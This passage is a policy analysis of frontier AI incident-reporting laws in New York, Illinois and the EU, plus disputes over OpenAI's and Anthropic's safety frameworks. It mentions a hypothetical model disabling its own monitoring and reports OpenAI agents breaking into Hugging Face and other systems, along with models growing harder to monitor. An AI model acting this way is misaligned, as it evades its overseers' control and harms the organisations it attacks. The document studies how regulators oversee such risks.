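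In New York, the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from a determination that one occurred or from a reasonable belief that one did, and the law does not say which applies when the two fall on different days. For example, engineers might find logs on a Monday showing that a model disabled its own monitoring, and the legal department might decide on Friday that this was a critical safety incident. If the clock starts with reasonable belief and the logs already supported one on Monday, the report is due on Thursday. If it starts with the determination, the report is due the following Monday. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies not to assume they can wait for final confirmation. Illinois avoids this ambiguity by using only the reasonable-belief trigger.

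A slow investigation can delay even that trigger, because the facts must support a belief that the event meets every part of the definition. For deception, this includes the requirement that the event demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

Like California, New York requires emergency notice within 24 hours when danger is imminent. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that this notice does not replace the 72-hour report to the state.

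The final law exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from New York's public-records law, the Freedom of Information Law, so the public will not see them. The exemption has no end date. The June bill had no special exemption for these documents. (In the Assembly print, the exemption for internal-use summaries cites the wrong section of the act, which is probably a drafting slip.) From 1 January 2028, the state must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

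New York lawmakers closed one gap in the California model. A developer that follows an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of New York's must send the state a copy of each incident report when it files the report with the federal government.

### The new office and its portal

The final law assigns oversight to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises how financial firms report cyber incidents. The state named the office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT was still very small in autumn 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the appointment of its first full-time employee on 21 September.

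DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, name their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which ones accept that the law applies to them. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. A company that doesn't file may also face the Attorney General's larger penalties for other missing documents.

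Large developers must also send DIGIT summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. According to National Law Review, the department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. If a company started using a powerful new model internally on 2 January 2027, the state might not learn of it from a summary until 30 April, almost four months later. A developer may ask for a different schedule, but unlike in California, the office must agree to it.

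DIGIT may adopt regulations and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident. Cooley notes that California's agency has no similar power. DIGIT could, for example, require a follow-up report on the cause of an incident, which the statute leaves optional. It is less clear whether DIGIT could also require developers to report stolen weights when nobody has been injured. The wording about additional requirements is broad, but a developer could argue that the legislature deliberately left such events out.

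A research centre that Hochul has opened at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James had announced an enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it.

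### What applies now and what starts later

In November 2026, only California's reporting duties are in force. New York companies can register, but they do not yet have to report incidents or publish frameworks under state law. The table shows when each duty begins in the three states.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | January 2026, within 15 days | January 2027, within 72 hours | January 2027, within 72 hours |
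| Transparency reports | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Internal-use summaries | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published framework | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Registration with the state | None | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Independent audit | None | None | January 2028 |
| First annual state report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

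A federal statute could displace some or all of these duties before the later dates arrive. Cooley reported in the spring that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

### Illinois and the independent audit

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 went to the governor on 26 June 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and he has since signed it. Developers will report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Its maximum penalties match New York's, and the law protects whistleblowers.

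The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The statute sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first results might not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

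The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. It is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict copying or note-taking.

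This access is the law's main contribution, because an auditor with internal records can check whether a developer ran the tests it committed to in its framework. An outsider cannot tell this from a system card alone. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls.

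However, the audit measures compliance, and the developer writes much of the standard. If a company promises in its framework to run one weak test of whether its model can help with biological weapons, and runs it, the auditor can report full compliance without deciding whether the model is dangerous. The audit also covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, so it leaves out incident reporting, which is in a separate section. An auditor may examine how a company identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework has to describe this, but the statute does not directly require the auditor to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. This omission is serious because few people outside a company would know about an unreported incident.

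Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It may redact the report only on the same grounds as in California. If an auditor found that a developer had skipped a promised test, the public should learn about it unless the developer could redact the finding on one of those grounds.

State officials can request access to the report, but the statute makes that access subject to the same redactions. The Attorney General would therefore have to decide whether to challenge a redaction without seeing the redacted text. Illinois also exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report that the state does obtain, along with the auditor's working papers, incident reports and internal-use summaries.

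Illinois also lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of the state act, but only if that rule requires independent audits as well as incident reports. Unlike New York, Illinois does not require the developer to send the state copies of its federal reports.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set, with Illinois adding the audit requirement. Shared terms make compliance cheaper for companies, but they also mean that all three states miss the same kinds of incidents. If New York had kept its June definition, it would have received reports of stolen weights and failed safeguards, and officials elsewhere could have seen whether the wider duty produced useful warnings or just paperwork.

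### A proposal to share reports between states

Most states have no frontier AI law and will receive no confidential reports of their own, even though companies offer their residents the same models. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. He starts with the danger of models that companies use only internally. For example, most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model.

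The text of the RAISE Act supports his idea. It lets DIGIT send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and it does not limit that phrase to New York or federal bodies. The financial department is also well suited to the idea, since it has handled confidential filings for years.

Confidentiality is the harder part, because New York can exempt a report from its own public-records law but cannot change the records law of Ohio or Texas. A state that received a report might have to release it, so DIGIT would presumably want an agreement on this before sending anything sensitive. Each additional recipient also increases the risk of theft. DIGIT could reduce both risks by sending a short warning and keeping the full report in New York.

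Sharing in the other direction would be difficult under the current laws. Illinois allows incident reports to go to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but this list does not clearly include other states. The three states with laws need an exchange less, because a developer that operates in all of them must report the same incident to each. The other 47 states would benefit most, though they would learn only about events that meet the shared definition.

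## The European Union: reports that go to the AI Office

In the European Union, developers report to a single body, the AI Office. It is part of the European Commission and supervises the most capable models on behalf of all 27 member countries. The office can obtain much fuller evidence than California, New York or Illinois can, but very little of that evidence has to be made public.

### From Article 55 to a voluntary code

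The AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act's 2024 text presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The incident clause, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, says they must send the AI Office relevant information "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days.

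DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident from Article 3 of the Act. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

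This definition is much wider than California's. A single death is enough, and property damage can count well below $1 billion. A model that led a bank to reject applicants because of their ethnicity could also qualify, since EU law prohibits such discrimination. But harm must still occur first. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised. It gives no figure for "serious" harm to property, for instance.

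The definition also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, while Article 55 applies to the company that made the underlying model. Another company often builds and runs the product, so the model's developer may learn of an incident only if a customer tells it.

Independent experts selected by the AI Office turned these general duties into specific ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments on safety and security that companies may choose to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

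The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories.

### What a Model Report contains

A signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the EU market. The report must include:

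- a detailed justification for accepting the model's remaining risks, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the methods testers used to bring out the model's full abilities;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had;
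- the safety and security measures, including the limitations of the safety measures;
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

This comes close to a full evaluation record. The random samples are especially useful because the developer cannot select the flattering ones. If a model scored badly on a test about biological weapons, an official may be able to tell from its answers whether it lacked the knowledge or refused to help.

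The company must also attach any available reports from independent outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. If it used no such evaluators, it must justify that. It may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it.

The company need only give the AI Office access to the report "by the time" it places the model on the market, which could be the same day. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late. The company must then provide an interim report that justifies its decision to proceed and describes any important changes to the wider risks, but this need not contain the evaluation results. Officials might therefore receive those results three weeks after the public has started using the model.

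Companies must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. A near miss, an event that could have become a serious incident, is one example of such grounds. Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month.

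Models that a company uses only internally do not need a Model Report, since the duty depends on placing a model on the market. It is unclear how far the Act covers these models, and Pistillo (2025) sets out legal arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. However, the Code requires the report on a released model to describe how the company uses that model internally to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

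### Which models have lighter duties

Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may include less detail in their Model Reports as far as their limited capacity makes this necessary. Companies of any size may use a second concession for what the Code calls a "similarly safe or safer model". The company compares the new model with an earlier one, the safe reference model, and must meet three conditions for each risk:

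1. It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. It knows of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

A cheaper, slightly weaker version of an existing model might qualify. The company would still have to file a Model Report and justify the comparison in it. But if the new model qualified for every risk, the company would not have to update the report every six months, publish a summary of it or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release.

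The concession is reasonable for models that are no more dangerous than their predecessors, if somebody has assessed the predecessor properly. However, a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a safe reference without having its own Model Report. The company only needs to know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

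### What the public receives

Signatories must publish summaries of their Model Reports and safety frameworks only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company makes this judgement first, and it has an incentive to conclude that little needs to be published. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level. The company may remove anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the Code does not require companies to describe and justify what they remove, and it sets no deadline for publication.

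Everything else stays with the AI Office under Article 78 of the Act, which requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, intellectual property, investigations and public security. The Code does not require companies to publish incident reports, even in summary. It also does not provide for an anonymized annual report on incidents like the one each of the three US states must prepare.

A European reader may therefore learn more about a model from a document that California requires than from anything the EU requires. A developer can publish one system card for both jurisdictions, but could make it much shorter if only the Code applied.

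### The incident deadlines

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with four deadlines for an initial report. They depend on the type of harm and apply "save in exceptional circumstances".

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of a model's weights | 5 days |
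| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

A company has to report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. It therefore cannot postpone its first report until it has finished its investigation.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, but the Code does not define involvement. Suppose a hospital network fails, and the company learns on 1 March that its model was running there. On 5 March its engineers first suspect that the model caused the failure. If involvement means being present, the two-day deadline passed on 3 March, before anyone suspected the model. If it means contributing to the failure, the report is due on 7 March. The second reading is more workable, though it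 gives a later deadline to a company that is slow to suspect its own model.

Unlike the three US state laws, the five-day category covers stolen weights even if nobody is hurt. Its legal basis is uncertain, however, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and Samwald and colleagues give the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading of the Code. A company whose weights were stolen could argue that it had nothing to report until someone used them to cause one of the listed harms. The AI Office could reply that the theft of a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars is itself serious harm to property. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face intrusion reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

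### What an incident report must contain

The initial report must cover seven subjects, to the best of the company's knowledge:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the material that shows the model's involvement;
- the company's response;
- any action it recommends to the authorities.

The company must then update its report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of the incident's resolution, it must file a final report that adds a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The report must also include any related patterns the company found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, so the AI Office may first learn of them from the final report on a more serious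 event or from an updated Model Report.

An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related risks. If a company files its first report on day 5 and finishes these measures on day 40, it has until day 100 to explain the root cause. Companies should give some of this explanation earlier, in their four-weekly updates, but only "as available". They must keep their records for at least five years.

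In November 2025 the Commission published the template for these reports. Sidhu and colleagues found that its date fields are undefined. According to act legal, the Commission also made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters because a company that fears its report will be used against it has a reason to interpret the definition narrowly.

### What changed after the third draft

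The experts revised the Code several times after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) listed 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final text has ten. Some of the reduction came from merging commitments rather than cutting them. For example, the third draft's separate commitment to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, is now part of the first commitment.

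The third draft contained no key performance indicators, which measure whether a company keeps its commitments. The draft said it had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. This made the AI Office more dependent on what companies chose to report, though the final version requires evaluation results and random samples, which give the office a good deal to check.

One of the draft's stated purposes was to give the AI Office enough visibility into trends in the development and use of the most advanced models. The final list of objectives omits this and refers only to assessing compliance, but much of the substance remains. A Model Report must still describe developments that materially change the wider risks, such as model reasoning that people find harder to read and new ways of improving models.

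### When the duties and penalties begin

Providers of new general-purpose models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, according to EUbusiness, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. During that year, the Commission could not fine a company for failing to report an incident. The AI Office instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. The Commission still describes these as its "first tool of choice" and expects to hold more.

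The Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Under the rule on safe reference models, a company could therefore compare a new model with an old one that it has not yet had to report on.

The Commission can now demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

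A 2026 amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed a different set of duties, which apply to high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of these systems to report serious incidents to national authorities (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

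Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the Omnibus passed, noted that this delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The delay may still reduce what the AI Office learns. Companies that build products on a model are often the first to see it fail, and many of them will have no reporting duty of their own for another year or more.

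### The Commission's requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests about three weeks after it gained its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August.

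Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission may fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and may evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

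OpenAI and Anthropic soon drew particular attention because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. At the end of July, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays, without independent verification, Euronews' account that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

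The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that it did so because the companies' incident reports had not given it an overall picture and it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

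The Commission's new questions cover how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies have since changed their safety practices. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The Code is designed to produce a detailed account of each serious incident, but it lets companies combine similar incidents in one report and does not require them to report totals regularly. So the Commission had to ask for a simple count. Even a regulator that received every required report on time could struggle to tell whether incidents were becoming more common.

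Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the Commission always begins with requests for information and could also open investigations. This suggests that it had not yet opened a formal investigation.

### Confidentiality and the objections to it

Protecting safeguards and commercial secrets, the Code's two grounds for removing material, is a good reason to withhold parts of a Model Report, which may contain a model's system prompt and security details. It is a weaker reason to withhold the number of incidents or the broad type of harm, since neither would help an attacker much.

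Confidentiality may also make companies more candid with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission before informing the public, which offers some support for this. But the Commission was about to gain the power to fine them, so confidentiality may have had little effect.

In November, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell in sending EU leaders an open letter. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and market withdrawals where necessary.

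The letter is mainly about weak verification, but confidentiality makes that problem worse. Researchers and competitors can look for mistakes in published test results, but if a company sends its results only to the AI Office, officials have to find the mistakes themselves. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for this work and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

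The European Commission says the AI Office also has a secure tool through which people who work with AI providers can report possible violations, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An employee who knows that a company left a failed test out of its Model Report could use the tool to report it, but an outside researcher would not have seen the report.

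## Evaluation results in the developers' published reports

Because the AI Office keeps Model Reports confidential, outsiders learn about a model's test results mainly from what its developer publishes. California lets developers decide what to assess for their transparency reports and how to assess it. Developers record many of these decisions in their frameworks, and an early dispute under SB 53 depended on one line in OpenAI's framework.

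### What the law leaves to the developer

According to the law firm Goodwin, SB 53 requires a large developer's transparency report to summarize the assessments that the developer conducted as part of its framework. The law does not name any tests, so the framework determines which results the report has to cover. If a company's framework provides for three tests of hacking skill and its engineers run a fourth, the company can argue that the report need not cover the fourth.

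The framework also sets the level of danger the tests are designed to detect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 people or $1 billion. Tests built around the higher figures could miss a model that is dangerous only by the lower ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written for legal compliance, uses California's figures.

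The duty to justify redactions may not expose a weak result, because leaving the result out of the developer's summary is arguably not a redaction.

Goodwin notes that a developer's framework must also explain how the developer decides when a modified model is different enough to need a new report. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to small updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides doubtful cases. A company could therefore improve a model in several small steps, judge each too minor to report, and end up selling a much more capable model than the one it last reported on.

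Models that stay inside the company need no public report. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, but it promises to publish results only for "major deployments". When a company does release a model, Mayer Brown (2025) explains, the transparency report is due before or at the same time as the release, so it can appear on the day customers start using the model.

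### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. A High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities by itself.

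The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that OpenAI did not seem to have put in place the safeguards its framework required for a model rated High.

The disputed line is in a table that sets out the safeguards for each danger level. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI promised "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and these safeguards are meant to stop it from deceiving staff or sabotaging their work. The line makes no exception for models that cannot work independently for long.

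OpenAI read an exception into its own safeguard requirement. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company called its wording "ambiguous" and wrote that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

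The quoted words appear in the framework's neighbouring column, which describes the risks and warns that a model with both capabilities could get around OpenAI's technical controls. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a safeguard against a danger that requires two capabilities may be unnecessary when one is missing. But the column about safeguards does not include that condition, so a reader has to take it from the column about risks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

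A second table in the framework is less clear. It lists long-range autonomy among the capabilities that OpenAI is still studying, and its listed response is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model with High or Critical capabilities. Taken literally, this covers every High model, including earlier GPT-5 models that OpenAI treated as High in biology. But OpenAI could say that the requirement applies only to models capable of long-range autonomy, because the table lists it as the response to that capability.

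Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the evidence was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. Irregular, a security company, tested the model and found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI's position. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. OpenAI also wrote that its own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

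OpenAI classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of skill, but for autonomy it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had applied the cautious rule to autonomy too, it would probably have needed them.

There was less disagreement about whether the safeguards existed. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project is right about what the framework required, OpenAI's system card is strong evidence that the company violated it.

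No authority is known to have settled the dispute over whether OpenAI complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, while OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nolan wrote about the dispute again in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) and reported no ruling.

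A court might first have to decide which document was binding. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, and OpenAI's reply, as reported by Nolan, disputed how the text was interpreted rather than whether it had legal force. But by July Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, and OpenAI now names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law. If a different document was OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February, the accusation would need another basis, such as the ban on misleading statements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also notes that it remains legally unclear when a company has violated its own framework.

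### A promise the developer can rewrite

SB 53 holds a developer to a document that the developer writes and may change. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and no official has to approve it. If OpenAI had added its condition about autonomy to the safeguards column before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and published a reason, the Midas Project would have had little to allege. Calvin similarly complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

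A developer needs some freedom to change its framework, because test methods quickly become outdated and a developer that could never correct a badly drafted promise would write very cautious ones. But the same freedom lets it remove a promise that becomes burdensome to keep.

OpenAI loosened its framework before SB 53 became law. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing more dangerous ones with suitable precautions. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Before doing so, it would have to confirm the rival's release rigorously, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival.

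The Frontier Governance Framework gives OpenAI another kind of protection because its commitments are less specific. OpenAI copied the definitions of High and Critical cyber capability into it almost word for word, as tiers 2 and 3, but did not attach particular safeguards to either tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but leaves out the line that caused the dispute in February. An official enforcing the new text would therefore have to argue about what was appropriate, whereas the old text contained a specific promise that the official could check. OpenAI does write that the two documents together describe its practices, so the Attorney General could still argue that ignoring one of them makes the company's public statements misleading.

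In the Preparedness Framework's strictest commitment, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level, the higher danger level, until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts told Nolan that the models involved appeared to be Critical. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed but noted that OpenAI might be able to avoid the commitment. One part of the definition requires a model to find unknown vulnerabilities "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used in the attack were severe enough.

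In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The pause was consistent with its promise to halt, but OpenAI was also writing the standard that would allow it to resume.

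### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions consisted largely of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards or, if it could not do so in time, pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Semafor reports that the new version dropped the pledge to pause.

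Anthropic (2026) reported that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Slower studies finished after more powerful models had appeared, and their results were ambiguous. Anthropic also complained that governments had acted slowly and that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness.

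Anthropic's other main reason was that a single company could not provide some of the later safeguards. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. Semafor quoted an executive who saw little sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

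The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company describes the safety goals in its published roadmap as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and will grade its own progress on them. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on how a model's abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report with few or no redactions, though in February Anthropic said its current models did not yet require this.

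Readers may learn more from these reports than from anything SB 53 requires, but they will find it harder to show that Anthropic has broken a commitment, because a company that misses a roadmap goal can give itself a poor grade. I think the reasons for dropping the pause are serious, especially the one about tests, but they support clearer thresholds and government help at least as well.

The change was lawful under SB 53. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it meets its legal duties through public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Even if the policy had been binding, the change would have complied, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the day it took effect, within the 30 days allowed. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four more versions by 8 July. For at least three of them, Anthropic also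 published a marked-up copy, which makes it much easier for outsiders to notice a weakened promise.

### Scores for the published frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so a company or reader can challenge a particular judgement.

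Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could have closed much of the shortfall.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
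| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably. Many also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, so an outsider could not later say that they had broken a commitment. The researchers found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification, which SB 53's 30-day rule now partly addresses.

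The percentages do not measure how safe the companies are. The researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises, that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. The criteria follow a risk management model that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, developed with colleagues, and another group might weight the criteria differently. The researchers also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

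The scores also date quickly. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that scored 34%. Making many specific commitments raises a company's score, but it also gives the company more ways to violate a law that penalizes broken promises. Legal penalties may therefore discourage the commitments that public rankings encourage.

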